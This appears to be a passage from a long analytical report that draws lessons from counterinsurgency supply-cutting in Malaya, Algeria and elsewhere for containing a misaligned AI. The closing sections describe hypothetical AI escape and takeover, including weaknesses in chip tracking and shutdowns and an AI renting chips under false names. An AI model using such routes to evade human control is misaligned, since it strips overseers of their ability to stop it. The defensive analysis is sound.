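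Better evidence comes from the few wars in which insurgents had popular support but lost tangible support, or the reverse. The first study had only five, which are described at the start of this history. RAND's follow-up, *Paths to Victory* (2013), has 17. It covers 71 insurgencies that ended between the Second World War and 2010, and its main analysis uses 59 of them. Governments won 28 of the 59. They reduced tangible support in all 28 of those wars, and in only two of the 31 they lost. In 14 wars, the government cut the insurgents' tangible support even though the insurgents stayed popular, and it won 12 of them. In the other three, most people supported the government, but it failed to cut the insurgents' tangible support and lost. The worry about cause and effect remains, but popularity did not save most of the insurgents who lost tangible support.

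In the larger study, resettlement's rating improved from "strong evidence against" to "minimal support", which means that it had little connection with winning or losing. RAND also dropped it from its list of bad practices.

The choice of wars may explain much of this improvement. The follow-up added Malaya and Greece, where governments moved large numbers of people and won. It also left 12 wars out of the core analysis, 11 because the researchers thought the end of colonialism or apartheid had decided them, and one because its outcome was unclear. Seven of the 12 are on Zhukov's list of wars with resettlement: Algeria, Kenya, Rhodesia, Angola, Mozambique, Guinea-Bissau and Namibia. In all seven, the colonial or white-minority government eventually gave up power.

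There is a reasonable case for leaving these wars out. If Portugal was going to lose its African colonies whatever its army did, we can't judge from Mozambique whether protected villages work. But resettlement may itself have helped turn people against colonial rule, as it seems to have done in Algeria. Leaving out the colonial wars removes some of the best evidence of this political harm, so the milder rating is only weak support for resettlement.

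### How the findings fit together

In *Debating the Malayan Emergency*, Stubbs quotes a harsher verdict from R. Marston, that resettlement had featured in only one successful modern campaign. Marston presumably meant Malaya. Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because Greece's government also won after moving hundreds of thousands of villagers, and Lichtenheld counts 21 victories among the governments that relocated civilians. The claim is easier to defend if it covers only large, permanent programmes that historians credit with much of the victory. Malaya is the only case in this history that clearly fits, and Stubbs disputes how much credit resettlement deserves even there.

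Marston's verdict and Zhukov's 47 percent can both be roughly right, because a government can suppress attacks in a district for three months and still lose the war. RAND's 2010 study found this pattern with other harsh methods. In 14 of the 22 wars that governments lost, they had at some stage gained the upper hand by combining escalating repression with collective punishment. Deportation could also bring early gains followed by defeat if it leaves the insurgents' other suppliers in place or makes new enemies faster than it removes old ones.

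In the 30 wars RAND studied, moving civilians was neither a reliable nor a necessary way to cut off insurgents. Eight of the nine governments that moved civilians lost, and every government that lost had met fewer than three of RAND's tests for reducing tangible support. So those eight moved people without cutting the insurgents' support enough to pass. Of the eight governments that did pass, seven had not moved civilians in the decisive phase of the war.

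Turkey is the exception, but its victory is weak evidence that resettlement works. RAND credits its government with 11 of 15 good practices, while no losing government had more than four. Any of those 11 might have made up for the harm from emptying villages.

Closing borders has a much better record. Governments that controlled their borders won eight of the wars in the 2010 study and lost one. This result overlaps with the one for tangible support, because less help from across the border is one of the ten tests. But it suggests that separation often works best when it stops weapons and fighters from coming in and does not require families to leave their homes. Böhmelt and colleagues likewise suggest controlling borders more thoroughly, which they think would probably cost less than resettlement.

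Controlling the border matters little when insurgents get their supplies inside the country, as they did in Malaya. A fence along the Thai border would not have stopped a rubber tapper from leaving rice under a tree. Rhodesia's protected villages had the opposite weakness, since they could not cut off what the guerrillas got in Mozambique.

Mismatches like Rhodesia's may be one reason resettlement has such a poor record. Governments seem to resettle people more often when rebels have a foreign backer and a sanctuary, even though villagers' help matters least in those wars. The low win rate is partly due to the difficulty of such wars, not the policy itself, but it probably also reflects governments attacking the wrong source of supply. RAND's researchers advise governments to work out what a particular group of insurgents needs and where those supplies come from before deciding how to cut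 them off.

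## What do insurgents do once they are cut off?

Insurgents who lose one source of supply can look for another, rebuild their network among the civilians the government has fenced in, reduce their numbers and wait, or move to a sanctuary. Malaya's guerrilla army, the MNLA, tried all four after the October 1951 Resolutions. It survived for another 38 years but never again came close to winning.

### Gardens, forest peoples and jungle forts

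Jungle farming was a key part of the party's new plan, according to an article on EHM, a website on Malaya's economic history. Command units moved deeper into the forest and relied more on the Orang Asli, Malaya's indigenous peoples.

The guerrillas learned to copy the smaller, untidier gardens of the Orang Asli, because pilots could spot large gardens and straight rows of vegetables showed that someone else had planted them. But any garden tied the guerrillas to one place from planting to harvest, and a patrol that found it could destroy the crop or wait for someone to pick it.

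Some Orang Asli groups traditionally lived by hunting and gathering. EHM's *Orang Asli the Forgotten First Peoples of Peninsular Malaysia* describes others that clear small plots for hill rice, maize and tapioca. The Orang Asli's knowledge of the forest was probably more useful to the guerrillas than their crops, since they could guide a unit and warn it of approaching soldiers. In 1953 British officials thought that about 30,000 of some 50,000 Orang Asli were under communist influence. That figure must have included many people who simply dealt with whichever armed men turned up.

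Free Malaysia Today's *British soldiers mistake Orang Asli recruit for communist guerilla and throw him* (2019) interviewed Andak Tin Tun, a veteran from the Semelai, one of the Orang Asli peoples. He remembered strangers walking out of the jungle at his village in Pahang in about 1953. The villagers feared they were guerrillas coming to take what little food there was, but they were British servicemen, and the British wanted Orang Asli as trackers. This is one man's memory from more than sixty years later, but it suggests that the guerrillas' new suppliers did not always give willingly.

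Moving the Orang Asli into settlements had killed many of them, so the government relied on its jungle forts instead. A typical fort had a small police garrison supplied by air, a clinic, and a shop where people could trade forest produce. Families who could get medicine and salt there had less reason to deal with the guerrillas, and the police were close enough to hear about any guerrillas who came by. Troops went into the jungle to destroy the gardens. In 1956 the government began to recruit Orang Asli into a fighting unit, the Senoi Praaq, to hunt the guerrillas. By the end of the decade very few Orang Asli were still helping the guerrillas.

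Moving deeper into the forest made the guerrillas harder to find, which reduced the government's advantage. But it also took them away from the people they hoped to recruit and the estates and police posts they wanted to attack, and a unit that spent its time growing tapioca several days' walk from the nearest road posed little threat.

Insurgents who lose foreign supplies may turn to local civilians instead. *The Fortification Dilemma* (2022) tests this idea with declassified data on border defences and violence in Iraq. It argues that rebels supplied from abroad can mount conventional attacks and get away with mistreating civilians. Once a government closes the border, they need local help, so they co-operate more with civilians and fight more like guerrillas. Closing a border therefore weakens the rebels but may make them more serious competitors for people's support. The MCP made a similar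 adjustment in its 1951 Resolutions.

### Working inside the New Villages

The party strengthened the Min Yuen, its civilian network, and told members not to demand so much from resettled villagers that it lost their support. Suppliers inside the fence had identity cards and jobs like everyone else, so the fence did not help the police identify them. According to EHM, this civilian organisation made it extremely difficult to end support for the guerrillas in any one area. In later operations, the government therefore spent a long time gathering intelligence and arresting suppliers before the main attack on the guerrillas.

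Of the four responses, this one did most to undo the benefits of resettlement, because the government faced the identification problem again inside its own settlements. The Vietcong did the same in the strategic hamlets with more success, partly because their armed units nearby could overrun a hamlet. In Malaya the insurgents' armed units were shrinking, so villagers had less reason to fear them or expect them to win.

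Outside the villages, the party tried to build a "united front" with trade unions and other sympathetic groups. It did better in Singapore than in Malaya. The British had read the Resolutions and knew what to expect. Both they and Malaya's elected ministers became quick to suspect communist influence in any left-wing activity.

### Retreat to the Thai border

By 1953 the party's Central Committee had moved to the Thai border, where its leaders were safer but far from most of their units. In December 1955 Chin Peng came out of the jungle to meet Malaya's elected leaders at Baling, near the border. He wanted them to recognise the party and let its fighters come out without initial screening. The elected leaders refused, and their firmness made the British more confident about handing over power. Chin Peng later said that without the party's struggle, Britain would have granted independence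 much later or not at all. Historians dispute this, and other people led the new country.

Surrenders made up about a fifth of the MNLA's yearly losses until 1957, when they rose. The demobilisation of 1958 shrank the force further. The figures below for years after 1952 are approximate, and those for the 1970s vary a good deal.

| Date | MNLA fighters | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | 7,300 | Attacks near their peak across Malaya |
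| 1952 | 5,800 | Smaller units, some moving into the deep jungle |
| 1955 | 3,000 | Leaders already at the Thai border |
| 1957 | Under 2,000 | Malaya independent, surrenders rising |
| 1960 | 500 | Almost all on the Thai side of the border |
| Mid-1970s | 2,000 | Renewed raids into Malaysia |
| 1989 | 1,200 | Peace agreement |

The guerrillas lasted so long on the border because the Malayan army could not freely follow them into Thailand, where they mostly avoided fighting the Thai authorities. Malaya's government could control its own villages but could not finish the war. It had to keep watching the frontier, which was still far cheaper than guarding half a million people behind wire.

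### The second insurgency, 1968–1989

The party started to rebuild its forces in 1962, with encouragement from China. On 17 June 1968 its fighters ambushed a convoy near the border and killed 17 members of the security forces, which began what Malaysians call the second Emergency. Small units crossed back into Malaysia, and assassins attacked policemen in the towns. In 1974 they killed the head of the national police, Abdul Rahman Hashim, in Kuala Lumpur. The worst of the violence was over by about 1975.

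The renewed war never threatened the government as the first one had. Party leaders on the border became convinced that spies had infiltrated their ranks, and they executed many of their own members. Two factions broke away. China could offer money and a radio station, but it was far from Malaysia and had other interests. It established diplomatic relations with the Malaysian government in 1974, and the radio station closed in 1981.

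When the party signed peace agreements with Malaysia and Thailand in Hat Yai, Thailand, on 2 December 1989, it had 1,188 members left under arms. 694 were Thai-born, and 494 said they came from peninsular Malaysia. The party had replaced some of its losses, but mostly with people from Thailand, where it was hiding.

### Why does outside supply matter so much?

A sanctuary lets a rebel army train recruits and replace its losses no matter how thoroughly the government controls its own villages. In *How Insurgencies End*, a RAND study of 89 insurgencies, Connable and Libicki (2010) found a strong link between sanctuary and the outcome. They called a sanctuary voluntary if the host country chose to allow it, even grudgingly, and involuntary if the host didn't want the insurgents but could do little about them.

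| Sanctuary | Insurgents won | Government won | Mixed result | Still fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 20 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Involuntary | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| None | 3 | 13 | 5 | 8 |

Insurgents with a voluntary sanctuary won 20 of the 32 wars that had a clear winner, while those with none won 3 of 16. Insurgents with an involuntary sanctuary did no better than average, but only six of their wars had a clear winner, too few to show much. Connable and Libicki suggest that a willing host may matter mainly because it tends to give other help as well. The MCP's position in Thailand was closer to the involuntary kind, since the Thai state gave it somewhere to hide but did not arm it.

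The pattern is similar for state sponsorship. By RAND's count, insurgents with a state sponsor won about twice as often as they lost, but those whose sponsor withdrew completely won only once for every four defeats.

These are correlations, and they may arise partly because foreign governments prefer to back rebels who look likely to win and drop those who are losing. Greece helps address this problem because Tito's break with the rebels had little to do with how their war was going. But the Greek army had also improved by then, so even that case does not isolate the effect of losing a sponsor.

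Al-Qaeda in Iraq, like the MNLA, could find most of what it needed at home. It lost its hold on Anbar province in 2007, within about a year, although it had not clearly lost its routes through Syria. Anbar was full of weapons from the old Iraqi army's stores, and many insurgents were former soldiers who needed little training. They most needed somewhere to hide, and they lost that when local tribes turned against them and American troops moved into the countryside around the towns. Some of the survivors moved north to Mosul and carried on from there.

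### France closes the Tunisian border

Algeria's rebels needed foreign supplies much more. The National Liberation Army (ALN), the armed wing of the FLN, started the war in 1954 with no more than 400 weapons, mostly hunting rifles and shotguns. After Tunisia and Morocco became independent in March 1956, the ALN opened camps in both countries to train recruits and store arms. By May 1957 it was bringing in about 1,000 weapons a month from Tunisia alone, according to Chemins de mémoire's *1958 A new Republic at war*.

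The French began with ordinary barbed wire. One night in August 1956, ALN fighters removed five kilometres of it. They left behind a page from a French tactics manual on why an obstacle is useless unless soldiers can fire on anyone trying to cross it.

The Morice Line, which the French started building along the Tunisian border in June 1957 and named after their defence minister, did not repeat that mistake. It ran for about 450 kilometres, from the Mediterranean to the edge of the Sahara. Most of it consisted of an electric fence about eight feet high, carrying 5,000 volts, with barbed wire and a belt of mines on either side. People could still get through. Médard, in *The military aspects of the Algerian War*, explains that the fence served mainly as an alarm:

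1. Fighters cut the wire or blew a gap in it.
2. Instruments at the nearest power station, never more than about 20 kilometres away, showed where the current had failed.
3. Artillery fired on the gap while mobile troops drove towards it.
4. If a large group had crossed, paratroopers arrived by helicopter to hunt it down before it could disperse.

The French built a shorter line along the Moroccan border, and their navy searched ships to stop the ALN from bringing in weapons by sea instead. The number of soldiers guarding the Tunisian border varied between 30,000 and 80,000.

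From January to May 1958 the ALN tried to force its way through in large groups. Médard puts ALN losses at 4,000 men and 4,500 weapons, and French deaths at 1,000. Other counts give roughly 275 French dead and 750 wounded, so his figure for French deaths probably includes the wounded. In the last big battle, near the town of Souk-Ahras, more than 1,000 fighters tried to break through at once. After that the ALN sent mostly small parties, and by mid-1959 some of its men in Tunisia were asking to go to prison rather than attempt the crossing.

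French commanders estimated that within a year of getting used to the task they were stopping 95 percent of attempts to cross. But they could not count the crossings they missed, and at least 300 fighters once got past without setting off the alarm. The supply of weapons is better evidence. Chemins de mémoire reports that by early 1958 only about 100 weapons a month were coming in from Tunisia, down from earlier levels. From 1960 the guerrillas inside Algeria had fewer weapons each year, although the ALN had tens of thousands stored abroad.

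The line still required resettlement. To keep its approaches clear, the French moved more than 70,000 people out of a strip behind it and shot anyone they found there. The line also had no effect on the camps in Tunisia. On 8 February 1958 French aircraft bombed the Tunisian border village of Sakiet Sidi Youssef, where the ALN had fighters, hitting a market and a school and killing about 70 people. Tunisia took the matter to the United Nations, and France had to accept British and American mediation and never attacked the camps again.

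### Did waiting pay?

By 1960 the ALN had stopped trying to win by force. According to Médard, about 30,000 of its men were in Tunisia and Morocco, waiting for a negotiated independence. Algeria gained independence through negotiations in July 1962. The Morice Line had kept the army outside Algeria out of the war, so it was then in far better condition than the guerrillas inside, who had borne the worst of the French offensives. Its commander, Houari Boumediene, marched it to Algiers that summer to help Ahmed Ben Bella take power, and in 1965 he took power himself.

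The Taliban waited even more successfully. American and allied Afghan forces defeated their army in 2001, but the Taliban recovered in Pakistan, and by 2006 they were strong enough to seize districts in southern Afghanistan. They took Kabul in August 2021 as the Americans left.

Most insurgents cannot count on winning by holding out. Connable and Libicki's figures do not support the view, held by some writers on guerrilla war, that insurgents win merely by not losing. Among all the wars with a clear winner, governments won 28 and insurgents 26. Among those that lasted more than ten years, governments won 17 and insurgents 13, and among those that lasted more than twenty, governments won 7 and insurgents 3. These differences are small enough to be chance, so they do not prove that delay helps governments, but they give insurgents no reason to expect delay to help them.

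A government can also use the time to rebuild. In 2002 Sri Lanka gave the Tamil Tigers much of what they had demanded, including control of territory in the north. The Tigers kept attacking, but the army rebuilt itself and had destroyed them by 2009. Victory may not last, though. Peru crushed the Shining Path, a Maoist movement, in 1992 without dealing with the grievances behind it, and the group was fighting again ten years later.

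The FLN and the Taliban were each waiting for a foreign army to leave, and both armies did. The British left Malaya too, but in 1957 they handed power to an elected government that most Malayans accepted. After that, the MCP was waiting for Malaysians to turn against their own state. People who might once have joined the party had votes, citizenship and better ways to earn a living, and each year fewer of them remembered why the war had started. Chin Peng had led the party for 42 years when it laid down its arms. Malaysia never let him return, and he died in Bangkok in 2013.

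## What does a misaligned AI depend on, and what could defenders cut?

Like a guerrilla army, a misaligned AI would depend on supplies that people provide. A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which does nothing until somebody runs it on specialised chips. The chips need electricity and cooling, and the system needs a network connection to affect anything outside the building. Somebody also has to pay the bills, replace broken parts and do other physical work.

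Such a system might one day act against its developers' wishes and resist being stopped. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the definition of loss of control from that year's International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Nothing on that scale has happened, so the evidence about how to respond comes from technical analysis, forecasts and exercises, and is much thinner than the evidence about guerrillas.

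### How long will AI need people?

An AI is self-sufficient once it can maintain its hardware, power and supplies without human labour. Until then, people could in principle stop a misaligned AI by refusing to supply it. After that, they would have to seize or destroy the machines it runs on.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, proposed a strict version of this milestone in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), a post for her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She asks whether AI systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would need robots to maintain power stations and data centres, and eventually to mine quartz, make silicon wafers and etch new chips. She thinks this might be possible within five years and more likely than not within ten.

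The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. The two debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026).

Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra suspects that poor software is the main reason today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Lee thinks their bodies, especially their hands, are also far behind ours, and that a robot can't replace a worker if it has to go back to the factory every week. Six years ago he saw small delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere.

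They also disagree about how many robots an AI would need. Cotra talks about millions, and Lee about 100 million or a billion. Suppose factories make 10,000 useful humanoid robots this year and double their output every year, and no robots wear out. The total would pass 5 million after eight more years and 100 million after thirteen. So even if Cotra and Lee assumed the same growth rate, they would expect self-sufficiency years apart, and Lee would add more time for breakdowns.

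Chip factories are another obstacle. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much of what those workers know is not written down. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. The fast improvement in AI software makes her argument about learning plausible, but it is much weaker evidence about how long a robot's joints will last.

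An AI's self-sufficiency also depends on what people choose to automate. Cotra points out that humans might still run a power station even when an AI could do it. A government could therefore delay self-sufficiency by keeping human crews in a few essential places, though she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate as quickly as they can.

An AI could become dangerous long before it was self-sufficient. Cotra thinks AI systems might take over while still relying on people for important physical tasks, and suggests a mostly automated system might need only thousands of human workers. Lee thinks it would need far more, perhaps tens of millions, working in mines, in forests and on telephone lines around the world, though he is unsure of the number. A larger workforce would help defenders, because tens of millions of people could stop such a system by refusing to work, while the AI could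 more easily pay or threaten a few thousand.

### Who controls the supplies?

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure an AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. He leaves out money and human labour. The table includes them because renting chips costs money and people still do most repairs, but its measures for those two are inferences from how banks and employers already work.

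| Supply | Who controls it now | What defenders could do | Who else would suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | A few chipmakers, data-centre owners and cloud companies | Track chips, check cloud customers, shut down a data centre | Other customers of the same data centre |
| Networks | Internet and telephone companies | Isolate a building, a company or a region | Anyone there who works, pays or calls for help online |
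| Electricity | Power companies and grid operators | Cut power to a site or a region | Homes, hospitals and waterworks on the same lines |
| Money | Banks and payment companies | Freeze or close accounts | Customers whose accounts look suspicious by mistake |
| Spare parts and new machines | Manufacturers and shipping companies | Stop deliveries | Other buyers of the same parts |
| Human labour | Employers and the workers themselves | Stop work at a site, or confirm orders with a known person | Businesses that depend on the site |

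Private companies control most of these supplies, so a government would need their help, often within hours.

### Tracking chips

Chips are the easiest supply to count, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones and most of those chips are in large data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should treat advanced chips much as they treat enriched uranium. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

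Under their plan, anyone selling advanced chips would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Firms with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres and could use sealed cameras to check between visits that the chips were still there. Officials would also verify the disposal of old chips so nobody could secretly resell them.

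The chips could help enforce these rules. A chip can measure how long signals take to arrive from several known places and work out its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. That is usually enough to tell which country it is in. It could also require a new digital authorisation regularly and stop working without one. If each authorisation lasted 14 days and the renewal dates were spread evenly, the issuing authority could stop renewing them for one data centre and half its chips would be off after a week and all of them after two, without anyone entering the building. But a fault at the authority could also stop chips that hospitals and banks were using.

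Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce the number of working chips in the wrong hands, not to provide perfect security. They designed the controls mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states. Extending the controls to a misaligned AI is an imperfect fit, because such an AI might start out on chips that its developer had bought legally. Officials could still use a register to find out which buildings could run it and whom to call.

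It would not show who was using the chips, because cloud companies rent them to many customers. Hendrycks and colleagues mention checking customers' identities as one way to prevent misuse, and class it among the problems that need constant attention rather than a single technical fix. If cloud companies knew which person or firm was responsible for each large account, they could close the right one without shutting out other customers.

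### Deciding how much to cut

Gruetzemacher sorts responses by how much they disrupt:

- Class 0 covers closer monitoring and local measures, up to shutting down one data centre.
- Class 1 includes shutting down groups of data centres, disrupting networks and disabling robots.
- Class 2 is an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power and factories. It could affect billions of people through lost food, water and medical care.

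He doubts that many incidents would call for closing just two or three data centres. A problem that has spread beyond one probably involves many copies or many systems acting together, so officials may have to move suddenly from a local measure to a national one.

The right response also depends on the cause. In what Gruetzemacher calls an accidental loss of control, no system is trying to defeat anyone. AI agents might compete for electricity or money so quickly that people can't intervene, much as automated trading can crash a stock market in minutes. He recommends circuit-breakers for this, meaning automatic cut-offs that engineers install in advance and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors already have them. If the cut-off fails, the system should disconnect by default.

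Against an AI that actively resists control, he recommends deliberate, increasingly severe steps, with more senior officials approving each one. Officials would keep every measure in place until they had confirmed that the AI was no longer a threat, because restoring power or networks sooner could undo what the measures had achieved. A shutdown might therefore last much longer than it took to impose, and the harm to the public would grow every day.

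Officials may not know at first whether they face an accident or an adversary, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework. His rule for when to act is also hard to use. He says a severe measure becomes justified when the damage from the incident roughly equals the damage the measure would cause. Taken literally, this would have officials hold off on severe measures until a disaster had already happened, even if acting earlier might have prevented it.

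Officials should compare the cost of a shutdown with the harm they expect it to prevent. In an invented example, cutting a region's networks would cost $10 billion. Officials think there is a 5 percent chance that an AI will otherwise do $1 trillion of damage, and that the cut would halve that chance. The cut would prevent an expected $25 billion of damage, so they should make it even though the AI has done no damage yet. If the chance of disaster were only 1 percent, the cut would prevent an expected $5 billion, and they should not make it. In a real crisis nobody would know these numbers precisely, but officials would still have to estimate them.

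### Three last resorts

Some scenarios assume that a misaligned AI has already spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, examined three ways the United States might respond alone and at short notice, and found serious problems with all of them.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send an electromagnetic pulse to the ground that can damage electronics and power grids. Nobody can know how much damage it would do without trying it. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. Vermeer roughly estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Other nuclear powers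 might mistake the launches for an attack and retaliate. People would also lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight any AI that survived.

He also considers shutting down the internet. Networks find each other by exchanging routing information, so the largest network companies could make most of the internet unreachable by withdrawing theirs. But many of those companies are outside the United States. Another target is the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are American. Other computers keep copies of the records, though, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day, and software may need names less than people do. Physically disconnecting everything looks impossible because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned.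 Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove it, and organise that work without the internet.

The remaining option is software that attacks the AI directly. Vermeer describes one kind that would spread across computers and use up the processing power the AI needs, and another, "hunter/killer AI", that would find the AI and delete it. Hunter software might have an advantage because it could use whole data centres. But software with enough freedom to defeat the AI might also be hard to control. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though he calls them highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would mostly save them for the clean-up after other measures had contained the AI.

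Vermeer's pessimism applies to a narrow set of options. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres and isolating parts of a network, though he expects them to be an important part of any overall strategy. He also assumes an extreme threat from an AI that might be able to survive without human maintainers. His analysis is good evidence that one country could not reliably cut off such an AI everywhere at once, but much weaker evidence about whether several countries, with plans already in place, could cut one off earlier.

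### What officials lacked in an exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, which ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Players acted as senior American officials advising the president. In the first half, a huge cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who had done it. In the second half, which took place a week later, the players learned that AI agents acting on their own were responsible. The agents were spreading worldwide and had begun to take control of factories.

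Players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for further Chinese moves, such as around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a misaligned AI, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first week could ruin the response in the next. Players did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

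In all four runs, players wanted to shut down the dangerous systems without shutting down everything, and doubted that the government could do it. Above all, they lacked a plan, and they had no detailed list of what to unplug first. They wanted backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China set up before any crisis. One group pointed out that the AI might have compromised ordinary telephones and email, so officials would need another way to talk to companies and allies.

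The exercise is better evidence of what people in that position would want than of what would work. Of the 50 player places across the four runs, analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33, and current or former officials filled only 17. Vermeer also helped write the report, so it is not fully independent of his own study. The players were told after a week who was responsible, which may be optimistic.

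Officials would also depend on companies for information. Smith and colleagues note that the American government has limited means of its own for watching an AI's behaviour, and would need to hear from the owners or operators of the affected networks. If those companies were slow to report a breach, officials might not be able to isolate a network or close an account in time to limit the damage.

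### What would cutting cost the defenders?

Defenders use the same chips, networks and power lines as the AI they are trying to stop. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure roughly in order of the harm that shutting them down would cause, from data centres, the least harmful, to power, the most. Networks are the second least harmful on his list, yet he thinks losing digital systems for a few days could badly disrupt supply chains.

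Cutting off a misaligned AI will become more disruptive as companies build AI into more of their work. Two US House committees have been investigating American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The inquiry began in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash received a letter in July. In the letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen accept that companies may choose these models because they are capable, cheap and easy to adapt.

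The committees are investigating security risks from Chinese models, not misalignment, but companies could find it hard to stop using any model that turned out to be dangerous. A company that has built its customer service or programming around one model needs a tested replacement before it can switch the old one off. The original developer can't switch the model off remotely, because the weights are on the company's own computers.

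Preparation can make it cheaper to cut what a misaligned AI depends on. In the invented example above, a network shutdown that cost $10 billion was not worthwhile when the chance of disaster was 1 percent. If backups and emergency supplies lowered the cost to $4 billion, the shutdown would be worthwhile at that same 1 percent, so officials could act on much weaker evidence. Jackson (2026) likewise argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience belongs at the centre of national AI strategy.

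Gruetzemacher wants large power facilities to keep a physical emergency switch that people control and no cyberattack can bypass. He would also prepare the public for losing power or networks, and thinks food is probably the easiest place to start. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he says no state has acted on their work.

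## Which lessons of counterinsurgency apply to a misaligned AI?

A government that cuts guerrillas off from their food doesn't need to persuade them, frighten them or know what they want. This makes separation attractive against a misaligned AI, whose aims people may not be able to work out. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that deterrence might fail against an AI outside human control, because deterrence works only on an opponent that notices threats, weighs consequences and changes its behaviour. Cutting off a computer's electricity, which in Schelling's terms is brute force rather than coercion, stops the computer whether or not the AI running on it responds to threats.

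The argument from counterinsurgency to AI has four premises:

1. The AI depends on things that people control.
2. Defenders can find those things and cut the AI off from them.
3. The AI can't replace them in time.
4. Cutting them costs the defenders less than it costs the AI.

If all four are true, people could stop an AI they could not outwit. Applying these lessons to AI is an inference, since the evidence comes from wars between people and nobody has tried to cut off a misaligned AI on this scale.

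Zhukov's model of resettlement helps to test the premises. Moving civilians out of a war zone corresponds to shutting down infrastructure that both people and the AI use. Three other quantities also have rough equivalents:

| Quantity in the model | In a war | With a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Government's selectivity | Share of its violence that hits real rebels | Share of the systems it shuts down that are really misaligned |
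| Government's outside resources | Reserves, conscripts and revenue | Fallback systems that keep society working during a shutdown |
| Rebels' outside resources | Foreign weapons, money and sanctuary | Chips, money and helpers beyond the defenders' reach |

The right-hand column is also an inference. Zhukov's formula assumes that frightened civilians are choosing a side, so defenders can't use its percentages to decide how many data centres to close. At most, it suggests which changes would help them.

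### Who has made the comparison?

Few writers on AI have used ideas from counterinsurgency, and none seems to have used them to argue for cutting off a misaligned AI's supplies. RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise didn't use counterinsurgency theory, despite its name. Colwell (2025) quotes the French counterinsurgency writer David Galula in *Is AGI An Asymmetric Threat?*, a post on a personal blog, but focuses on an AI that wins people over through propaganda and doesn't discuss cutting off its supplies. Hendrycks and colleagues compare an escaped AI to a rogue state like North Korea, which has taken billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft.

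Gruetzemacher comes closest to applying counterinsurgency to a misaligned AI. His plan centers on cutting the AI off from the infrastructure it needs, which he calls its "survival dependencies." He models the plan on nuclear crises and stock-market circuit breakers, though, not guerrilla wars.

Other writers compare a misaligned AI to a spy. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that government agencies and contractors should treat the AI models they use in high-stakes work as possible insider threats, because a model could do harm with access the agency had given it. An article in *Lawfare* compares misaligned AI to Robert Hanssen and Aldrich Ames, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI and the CIA.

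A misaligned AI is more like a spy while it is still running where its owners put it, and more like a guerrilla after it has escaped and has to find its own chips and money. Malaya's Min Yuen resembled both, since its members held identity cards and ordinary jobs while supplying an army in the jungle. A misaligned AI inside a company could likewise support copies running elsewhere.

### Does the AI depend on people?

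People still make the chips, run the power stations and do most of the repairs, so the first premise is true today. It could stop being true without anyone being sure that it had. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects a period when robots do much of the work, people still do a few tasks, and it isn't clear how hard those people would be to replace. Officials might then wrongly think they could stop an AI by withdrawing human labour.

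Defenders benefit from limiting what a misaligned AI can get from human infrastructure, but they would weaken their own position if they reduced how much the AI needs it. Making AI "less dependent on human infrastructure" is an ambiguous goal because it could mean either.

Suppose a misaligned AI needs 1,000 chips to carry out its plans and can rent 5,000 under false names. Defenders close enough accounts to limit it to 500, so it can't proceed. Then somebody finds a way to run the same model on a quarter of the chips. The AI now needs only 250, so the 500 it can still rent are enough, even though the closed accounts remain closed.

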